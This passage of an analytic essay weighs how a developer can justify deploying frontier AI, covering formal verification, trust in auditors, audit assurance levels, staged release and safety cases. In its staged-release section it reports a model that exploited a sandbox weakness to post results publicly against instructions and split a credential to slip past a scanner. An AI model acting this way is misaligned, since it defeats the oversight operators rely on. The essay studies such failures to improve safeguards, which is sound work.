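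De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) wrongly predicted that a verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for real software. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, list proofs of sophisticated hardware components, optimising compilers and parts of operating systems. They also have a good answer to the complaint that nobody reads the proofs, which is that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, and programmers trust it because they trust the compiler. Human readers are sometimes the weaker check. Reviewers spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and concluded that they could not check it thoroughly. Hales then started a project to have computers check it.

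The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that the paper had made some excellent observations but presented the dispute as one between sensible engineers who ignore verification and the most naive supporters of verification. In *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), Lipton reported that a colleague of the editor of a forthcoming collection of classic papers had accused the 1979 paper of "polemical overreach".

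Its objection about specifications has lasted better. People start with an informal idea of what a program should do, and no formal method can establish that the written specification captures it. Asperti and colleagues repeat an answer from 1979, that showing a program to be correct takes one formal step and one informal step, and neither is valid without the other. They thereby concede most of the objection. Machine checking makes social scrutiny of the proof unnecessary, but people still have to examine the specification. The specification of one company's product may get very little scrutiny, even if it is checked with a widely used 300-line program that has probably had plenty.

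### What to put in the specification

De Millo and colleagues mention that computing the payroll of the French national railway required more than 3,000 pay rates. Writing these down is tedious but possible. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that this would need a very detailed world model, since whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then someone would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

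The developer could also use something easier to measure in place of harm, such as the number of complaints. Such measures tend to stop tracking harm when a capable system optimises for them. For example, a chatbot could reduce complaints by persuading people not to make them.

Supporters reply that many useful specifications are simple. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts can also help. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can completely define what it means to recognise one correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems will help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications give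 different results.

The evidence so far suggests that AI systems should not write specifications unsupervised. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which language models translated ordinary English into a formal planning language. Between 24.8% and 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. The survey notes that translations like these are usually valid in form, so a proof checker would not reject them. A developer who relied on a mistranslation would get a valid proof that the agent obeyed the wrong rule.

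### Proofs about a model of the world

Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban on superintelligence, but they do not ask for a proof of safety. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for their book, answers no. They think a proof that a superintelligence would be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the world works. Their example is an attack called rowhammer. Someone might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot change a certain memory cell, but the proof would assume ideal transistors. Real transistors interfere with each other electromagnetically, so an attacker can still change the cell by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side.

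They add that they approve of society taking justified risks, and that they support a ban because they consider the danger extreme. A developer could therefore satisfy them without a proof, though they think current methods are nowhere near good enough.

Tegmark and Omohundro would respond to rowhammer by extending the proofs to the hardware, using sensors that detect tampering and physical models of the chips. More ambitiously, Dalrymple and colleagues consider world models that people could verify against the laws of physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that this could work. He thinks a design with such a proof would need an infeasible amount of computation, and that the proof might lose its relevance if physicists revised their theories.

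Possible revisions to physics seem the smaller problem, since current theories are already extremely accurate for the conditions in which computers operate. The detailed facts are harder to get. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that software could not obtain good enough models and data about initial conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. A molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

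Supporters of this view have two main replies. The first is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least writes them down where regulators can challenge them. This seems right, and it is an advantage over a summary reporting that the test results looked acceptable. The second is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to model. This is less convincing. A dangerous system needs only one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover everything the system might do. The system's model of the world also doesn't have to be one that people can read.

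People are particularly hard to model. The tank's world model allows any demand from 0 to 5 cm a minute instead of predicting what the townspeople will do, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, asked how anyone would do the same for human psychology. For a chatbot, a cautious model would allow every reaction a reader might have. But some reader might react badly to almost any sentence, so the verifier would approve almost nothing. If the developer rules out unusual reactions, the verifier will approve some answers, but the guarantee will not cover the people most likely to be harmed.

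Dalrymple and colleagues also want operators to monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong, and to keep a trustworthy backup that can take over. In the tank, a falling level with the valve open would be such a sign. A critic in the same discussion called monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That is a little unfair, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and monitoring can show when it no longer is. But monitoring will not always give enough warning. An operator has time to deal with a leaking tank, but may have none if an agent has already sent out the wrong file.

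### What developers can prove today

If *The Singapore Consensus* is right about the limits of current methods, a developer who strictly followed the rule would have to stop deploying frontier models as general assistants.

Checking an agent's actions one at a time is more practical, but it does not yet work nearly as well as it does for the tank. Dantas and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's whole task. The most mature method is to monitor the agent while it runs. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. In another study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, the monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely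 and correctly because they found other unsafe routes.

The tank's overruling program works because someone chose the limits so that every permitted level leaves at least one safe valve setting. A rule that blocks bad actions one at a time does not ensure this. An agent can still combine permitted actions into a harmful plan or reach a point where no safe action will finish the job. These figures are weak evidence, however, because seven of the survey's nine main claims have its lowest certainty rating, and each of those seven rests on only one or two studies.

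Recent work has concentrated on ordinary software and on rules that businesses can write down. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, recommends combining the creativity of AI with formal specification and proof, because programs are useful only if they are correct or nearly so. Meijer (2026), in the talk *Return of the Theorem*, proposes that an AI agent act only after a solver has proved that its plan complies with formal business rules. An agent might, for instance, have to show that a manager approved a refund before paying it. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* reports that the Beneficial AI Foundation has begun a project to verify code used by the messaging service Signal. Runtime Verification sells this kind of work and so benefits from demand for it, but it makes a reasonable point that AI agents can now look for weaknesses in minutes, which would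 mean that AI is making bugs more dangerous as well as making proofs easier to produce.

The approach also receives public money through Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked when he helped write the 2024 proposal. In the latest programme thesis, Ammann (2026) writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, while the ability to verify it has not kept pace. The programme aims to close this gap by making mathematical modelling and formal verification much faster and extending them to more fields, but Ammann does not report that anyone has done so yet.

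Even sympathetic critics want narrower claims. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likes formal verification and favours working on several approaches at once, but thinks many papers promise too much. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought most of the guaranteed-safe programme was too immature to help if powerful AI arrives soon, but wanted to keep the work on using AI to improve software security. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend combining methods, and say that secure software or a reliable remote off-switch would be valuable even if they don't achieve their larger aims.

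The designer could use this narrower version without waiting for a proof about the model itself. She might let the model write control software for water tanks if a checker accepts a proof about each program before anyone installs it. She could not use the same argument to approve a chatbot that gives medical advice. The commenter who asked about human psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if developers limited AI systems to tasks they could formally verify. That fraction matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to accept the rule, and it depends on how many tasks people can specify and how quickly AI learns to find proofs.

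## The view that others may verify on the designer's behalf

A proof checker lets the designer accept a proof without knowing anything about the person who wrote it. Most claims about a frontier model have no proof for a computer to check, so she will usually have to rely on people. Some think this is acceptable even if she cannot verify the model herself, as long as somebody competent has verified it and she has good reason to think so.

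### Why nobody checks everything

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) points out that he holds far more beliefs than he could ever check, such as the belief that smoking causes lung cancer. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them. He argues that for one person, B, to believe something on the word of another, A, B needs good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B might know, for example, that A has studied the question for years and that other specialists respect her work.

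A designer may believe that a model gives no useful help with making a pathogen because she trusts a biologist who has evidence for it. Her reasons for trusting the biologist add nothing to that evidence, but Hardwig thinks her belief is still rational, even if she could not follow the biologist's reasoning. If she studied the subject for a few weeks and made up her own mind, she would probably end up with a cruder and less reliable belief.

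Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Work on the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and the result would have been obsolete long before one person finished. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something when only others hold the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. A developer with hundreds of staff is in much the same position as the physicists.

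However, Hardwig is writing about what to believe, while the designer has to decide whether to approve something that could hurt people. He says that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layman's, but the best opinion available may still not be good enough to act on. The designer can also accept the biologist's estimate of the risk and still think the risk is too high. In *On epistemic dependence*, Shevchenko (2024) mentions a gap between knowledge and understanding as another possible drawback. The designer may know that the model passed its tests but not understand what would make it fail, and she will need that understanding when a customer proposes a new use.

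### A fault that reviewers could not see

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave a famous example of how reliance can go wrong. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes tampering with a compiler, the program that turns source code written by people into instructions for the machine. He did it in three steps:

1. He altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
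2. He added a second alteration, so that whenever the compiler compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it put both alterations into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this version, installed it, and deleted both alterations from the source code.

The source code of the login program and of the compiler now showed no sign of tampering, but the old compiler still passed the alterations on to each new one. A competent and honest reviewer could have read every line without finding anything wrong. Thompson concludes that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and adds that tampering at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a chip, is even harder to detect.

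In "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson argues that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all use of computers, including Thompson's own, since he did not build the hardware. It would certainly rule out frontier models, because nobody wrote their weights. Thompson's abstract is milder and suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than a statement that it is free of Trojan horses. The designer is then relying on people again, though she now knows that an honest reviewer can miss a fault by looking in the wrong place.

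Someone who cannot verify either of two compilers can still learn a lot by using both. A note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture mentions a countermeasure developed in a PhD dissertation. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. An unexplained difference suggests that the suspect compiler contains something its source code does not. The unrelated compiler can have many faults, as long as it does not contain the same hidden code.

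### When reliance is reasonable

Hardwig accepts that a layman may sometimes refuse to believe an expert, because the expert may have a stake in the answer, be lying, be unwilling to admit a mistake, or be giving in to pressure from colleagues. These are all problems of honesty. Thompson's example shows that a checker also needs access, since his reviewer could see the source code but not what the compiler did with it. The checker must also be competent.

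The designer is badly placed to judge any of this, so others also need a way to find out if the checker is wrong. Hardwig thinks bias matters less among specialists because they can test each other's arguments. If other specialists cannot see the evidence behind a confidential audit, they cannot test the audit, and the designer loses much of this protection. If the specialists disagree and she cannot tell who is best, Hardwig says she should suspend belief where she can. She can suspend belief about the facts, but she still has to approve the model or hold it back.

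Anthropic similarly says that outside evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Expertise includes noticing when an evaluation has failed, for example because the model was only pretending to be aligned. These conditions are hard to meet because evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, and Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California has only just legislated for standards.

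The designer should also make sure that the check she relies on took place. There was some confusion about whether METR was an auditor, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an online post, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. Even when someone has done a check, the result is easy to misread. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. But it found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Someone who heard only that METR agreed might reasonably rely on METR's judgement, but would be wrong to think that METR had endorsed Anthropic's argument.

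### What an audit can conclude

Brundage and colleagues want people who rely on audits to know how much assurance each one provides. In their proposal, auditors would assess whether a developer follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security failures such as theft of a model's weights, and harms that emerge as people use AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

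Auditors would also examine the company as a whole, because they can judge one system correctly and still misjudge the developer. A company might control its public chatbot carefully while its staff use a riskier research model that no auditor has seen. It might relax a content filter a week after the audit, so the same model behaves differently. A thief who stole the model's weights could run it without the company's filters. Auditors need to look at the company's models, how it makes decisions, and how it uses its computing hardware.

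A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. In Hardwig's account of joint research, one person knows one fact, another knows a second, and somebody has to know that the conclusion follows from both. A safety audit can easily have nobody in that last role. For example, one specialist may find that a model refuses harmful requests in a single conversation, and another may find that each of its software tools works as intended, while nobody checks what the model can do by combining tools over many hours.

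Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of a model and some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that only skilled testers can bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
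| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internal workings, decision records and interviews across the company | Negligence; selective use of favourable results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
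| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers; unknown flaws in cryptographic tools |

The assurance levels measure confidence in a finding, not safety, so auditors could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

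At AAL-1, auditors might report that they tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They would largely take the company's statements at face value and say very little about its other models. At AAL-2, they might confirm that they had repeated the company's own capability tests and that it had followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, they could support the claim that the company had not secretly done a training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 is for cases where auditors must assume the company is trying to cheat, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

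Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR drew on some measurements of its own, but Anthropic supplied all the non-public evidence, which consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The review fits the description of AAL-1 well, since METR would have had trouble discovering something Anthropic wanted to hide.

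Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and that the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in early and late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI for seven years, as saying that companies "kind of write their own rules" about outside checks.

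An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when those change. The designer should therefore compare that list with the system she is about to approve.

### What a passed audit is worth

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and auditors catch 75% of such faults but wrongly flag 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. The auditors pass 25 of the faulty models and 855 of the sound ones. A model that passes therefore has a 25 in 880 chance of being faulty, or about 2.8%.

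Suppose a second, equally good team audits the 880 models that passed, and its mistakes are independent of the first team's. It passes about 6 of the 25 faulty models and 812 of the 855 sound ones, which lowers the chance that a model passing both audits is faulty to about 0.8%.

But the first team may have missed those 25 faults because they appear only after several hours of continuous use, and neither team runs tests for that long. In that case the second team also misses all 25, and the chance of a fault stays at about 3%. If it catches a fifth of them, the chance is about 2.4%. A weaker team with a different method could do better. If it catches only half of all faults, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first team's, the chance falls to about 1.5%. So the designer should ask how the second team worked as well as how good it was. Two AAL-1 audits that rely on the same documents from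 the developer will both miss whatever the developer left out.

A pass is also less reassuring if the model was more likely to be faulty before the audit. If half of all such models had the fault, the same auditors would pass 125 faulty models and 475 sound ones, so a model that passed would have a 21% chance of being faulty. In real audits, nobody gives the designer these numbers. Brundage and colleagues describe the kinds of problem that auditors can find at each level, but not what share they will find. A single detection rate also cannot describe a whole audit, since the same team might catch most careless mistakes but almost no deliberate concealment.

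The acceptable chance of a fault depends on what the fault is. A 0.8% chance is probably acceptable if the fault is making mistakes in invoices, but it is unacceptable if the fault is helping somebody start a pandemic.

Developers should take a flag seriously, but it is not conclusive. In the original example, the auditors flag 75 faulty models and 45 sound ones, so a developer who disputes a flag will be right more than a third of the time. This justifies a further check, but not ignoring the auditors.

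### Public and private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how nine existing auditing regimes divide the work between governments and private firms. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

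Governments tend to do more of the auditing where a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checks are expensive and auditors have to see sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only judges the auditors. There are too many kinds of device for the government to check each one, and most could do relatively little harm.

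Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure for choosing an auditor. They first use those four features to judge how critical an audit is. A highly critical audit should go to a public body or to auditors it appoints. For other audits, they ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, and choose the type of auditor that fits best.

For AI, they conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in tests that involve critical risks such as national security, require access to a model's internal workings, and expose sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could handle most audits of governance and security, along with standard tests that only require sending the model questions. The designer might therefore want a government team with security clearances to answer the question about biological weapons. A private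 firm would probably be enough to check whether her company followed its own release procedure.

Governments would need many more people for this. Stein and colleagues estimate that one threat might occupy up to a dozen auditors, and that a jurisdiction such as the United States could need hundreds of auditing staff. They scaled the staff numbers of other regulators to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Among the industries with the most critical audits and the most concentrated markets, the results ranged from 100–200 people, based on medical devices, to 1,250–2,000, based on nuclear cybersecurity. They call these figures rough approximations.

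A more serious limitation is that the study describes who does the auditing but not how well it works. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works well when the auditors' strengths suit the risks. A government can be formally in charge of an audit and still leave much of the checking to the company. Aviation is one of the study's clearest cases of public involvement, yet Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of excessive self-certification by the manufacturer.

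Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the auditing, with governments setting minimum standards and punishing negligence. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new models, and they do not want any one institution to hold too much power over AI. The two papers mostly agree about governance and security audits but disagree about who should lead the most sensitive model tests. Even so, Brundage and colleagues expect that AAL-4 audits would need government involvement, partly for access to national security information.

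### When no expert has a working method

Hardwig says that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose the designer relies on her safety team's summary, the team relies on an outside auditor, and the auditor relies on a test for hidden aims. If the test cannot distinguish models with hidden aims from models without them, nobody in the chain has the evidence, even if each person has good reason to trust the next.

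The arithmetic from the earlier example applies to outside auditors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have hidden aims, and auditors flag 5% of the models with hidden aims and 5% of those without. They pass 95 models with hidden aims and 855 without, so a model that passes still has a 10% chance of having hidden aims. The designer would learn nothing from these audits, or from more of the same kind, however honest the auditors were.

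A weak method is much better than a useless one. If a model has a 10% chance of having hidden aims, checks by five teams could lower that to about 4.5% for a model that passes all five. This assumes that each team catches 20% of models with hidden aims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and that the teams' mistakes are unrelated. The physicists in Hardwig's example also pooled their work to learn something none of them could have found out alone, but each group had a method that worked.

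Hardwig's definition of an expert limits his argument in the same way. He defines experts as people who have carried out long, systematic inquiry, and he claims that they are more likely to be right when such inquiry is an effective way to settle the question. If nobody yet knows how to investigate a model's aims, a distinguished researcher who says the model has no hidden aims may be doing little better than guessing.

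It is hard to say how many safety questions are like this, but the people who check AI systems are fairly pessimistic. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), AI companies and outside evaluators said that the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

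Evaluators have some reason to overstate what they can do, so these admissions are credible. But ensuring that a system always behaves as intended is a very demanding standard, and an evaluator who cannot meet it may still be able to tell whether a model gives useful help with a particular kind of cyberattack. The designer has to consider each property separately, because an auditor who deserves her trust on cyberattacks may be unable to check for hidden aims.

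The designer can also rely on experts to tell her what they do not know. If competent auditors say that no current test can rule out hidden aims, she has as much reason to believe them as when they report a finding. She should then make her decision assuming that the model might have hidden aims, however many other audits it has passed.

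## The view that limited evidence permits limited use

The leading developers mostly accept some use of a model even if no test can rule out hidden aims in it, though a designer might instead conclude that nobody should run such a model. They argue that nobody ever fully verifies a complex system, so the evidence a developer needs should rise with the access and power it gives the system. Modest evidence might justify letting 200 employees try a model under supervision. The developer would need much better evidence before selling it to millions of customers or letting it run a hospital's computers.

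OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is probably the plainest statement of this view. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. Developers will therefore discover some faults only by using the model, and OpenAI wants them to find these faults while few people have access and somebody can still stop the model.

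### Starting with a few users

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small group and widens access if no serious problems appear. Suppose a fault makes a model delete somebody's files once in every 10,000 tasks. If 200 employees each give it ten tasks a day, they will lose files about once every five days, and the company will probably notice within weeks. If the company instead releases the model straight to the public, where customers give it five million tasks a day, they will lose files about 500 times a day until somebody stops the model.

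A small trial can also miss faults. If the fault appears once in ten million tasks, the employees will take about 14 years to encounter it, on average, and the public will take two days. The employees may also never use the model in the way that triggers the fault. Staged release works best for fairly common faults that do little harm the first few times.

Developers also use several safeguards against the same harm, so that one failure is not enough to cause it. They might train a model not to delete files without permission, let it work only on copies, and have a second program monitor its actions. This helps less if one failure can defeat several safeguards. For example, a model that breaks out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) may also be able to switch off the monitoring program if it can reach the computer that program runs on.

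OpenAI's example of learning from limited use is a model that can work alone for very long periods. Staff had it compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's own instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. On another task, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. It openly stated that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

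OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that can pause the session. The monitor examines the whole sequence of actions because each step may look acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

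This is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repairs worked, because OpenAI chose the situations, judged the results itself and did not report how often the safeguards caught problems. It rated everything the safeguards missed as low-severity. In one of these cases, the model tried to kill every process it was allowed to kill on a machine, but the command timed out and did nothing.

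### Taking a safety case apart

A developer who allows limited use has to explain why the evidence is good enough for that use, and can do so with a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They later spread to industries such as petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown that a design was safe by following fixed rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question this approach, partly because the rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of their own systems comprehensively.

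The main claim in a safety case is about an outcome, so a developer must show more than that it used the best available tests. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer claims that the yearly chance of its system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why they add up to it, and the evidence supports the smaller claims. All of this holds only under certain assumptions. For instance, the developer might assume no more than a year's worth of improvement in the prompts and software that people use with the model, and write a new case once improvements exceed that. Readers should treat the system as unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

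In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort arguments that a system is safe into four categories. The simplest is inability, meaning the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. If the system is too capable for that argument, the developer can argue from control, meaning its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, or from trustworthiness, meaning the system could cause one but would not. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to AI advisers that have earned enough trust to judge whether the system is safe.

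In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought that safety cases for the systems of the time could rely on inability, the argument that a system isn't capable of causing serious harm. That argument has become harder to make. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A developer in that position needs one of the other arguments, at least for hacking.

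Suppose the designer's employer wants 200 of its engineers to use a coding assistant for three months. The assistant will work on a copy of the company's code, inside a sandbox with no internet access. Each change it proposes will go through an automatic scanner and then to an engineer for approval. The developer claims that the chance of the assistant causing a serious outage or data leak in that time is below one in 1,000. It breaks this down as follows:

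| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot act outside its sandbox | Testers spent two weeks using the same model to look for a way out and found none | Two weeks was long enough, and nobody adds a network connection later |
| Harmful code rarely gets past the scanner and the engineers | Testers planted 200 harmful changes, and only 4 got past both | The assistant's harmful code would be no harder to spot than the planted code |
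| The assistant has no other way to do serious harm | Two teams separately listed the ways it could do harm and found only these two | Neither team overlooked anything |

This is an argument from control. Inability would not work, because a model that can write useful software can also write damaging software.

However, the checks missed 2% of the planted changes. Even if the sandbox is perfect and the assistant submits harmful code at most once, the developer can keep the risk below one in 1,000 only if the chance of that submission is below 5%. The table doesn't show this, so the case also needs a claim about how the assistant tends to behave, which is partly a claim about trustworthiness. A summary reporting that the checks catch 98% of harmful code might well have hidden this gap.

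The risk also depends on what the developer does after a failed attempt, which can matter as much as the quality of the checks. If the assistant submits harmful code ten times, and each submission has an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. If the developer shuts the assistant down the first time anyone catches harmful code, the chance stays at 2%, because the assistant can't try again after a failure.

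If the developer fills the gap, the designer could approve this trial without believing that the model is safe in general. When a manager later asks to connect the assistant to the internet, the designer can point to the assumption this would break.

### Safety cases for training

A developer also has to run a model to train it, so some decisions about limited use come well before release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company's largest planned run would stay on hold while smaller runs and evaluations provided more evidence of alignment. OpenAI thus treated a very large training run much as it would treat a wide release.

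On 28 September 2026, it published guidelines for deciding when such runs may go ahead. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

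1. The company writes a safety case that covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the run.
2. A colleague writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the research head or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
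4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time during the run, training stops automatically.
5. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The senior leader in charge of the run is responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company considers this in performance reviews. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. If the model wrote or graded training data for another model, shutting it down would not remove its influence.

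The procedure makes it easier to stop a run than to continue one. One reviewer can block training but cannot force it to go ahead, and if everyone ignores an alert, the run ends. Automatic pauses do not help if someone acknowledges an alert and wrongly judges it harmless, so people still have to judge well and quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can now stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. But under the company's targets in August, staff could receive an alert up to 30 minutes after a concern arose and then take another 30 minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm. Together, those delays could last an hour, which is as long as the long-running model needed to find its way out of the sandbox.

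OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability. This matters because proponents of safety cases for AI often appeal to their record in those industries. The guidelines are still better than an informal decision to go ahead, but a run that passes them has not met the standard required of a nuclear plant.

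### Different evidence at different stages

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers all three. OpenAI says a model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage, and that it evaluates both the model and the safeguards around it.

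OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research stage, so it depends heavily on containment. It believes developers should now train frontier models without live access to the internet. It tests this containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. At this stage, evidence that the containment holds matters most.

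When OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees want it to do practical work. According to IT之家, they can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI can no longer seal the model off, so it relies more on alignment, real-time monitoring and limits built into the surrounding system. When it deploys a model externally, it also has to allow for uses it may not have thought of.

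As a model gets wider access, its reviewers need more evidence, and also evidence of a different kind. In the terms Clymer and colleagues use, the developer starts with an argument from control and moves towards one from trustworthiness. This is awkward because the developer comes to rely more on the claim that is harder to test. Engineers can attack a sandbox and see whether it holds, but nobody has a reliable way to check a model for hidden aims.

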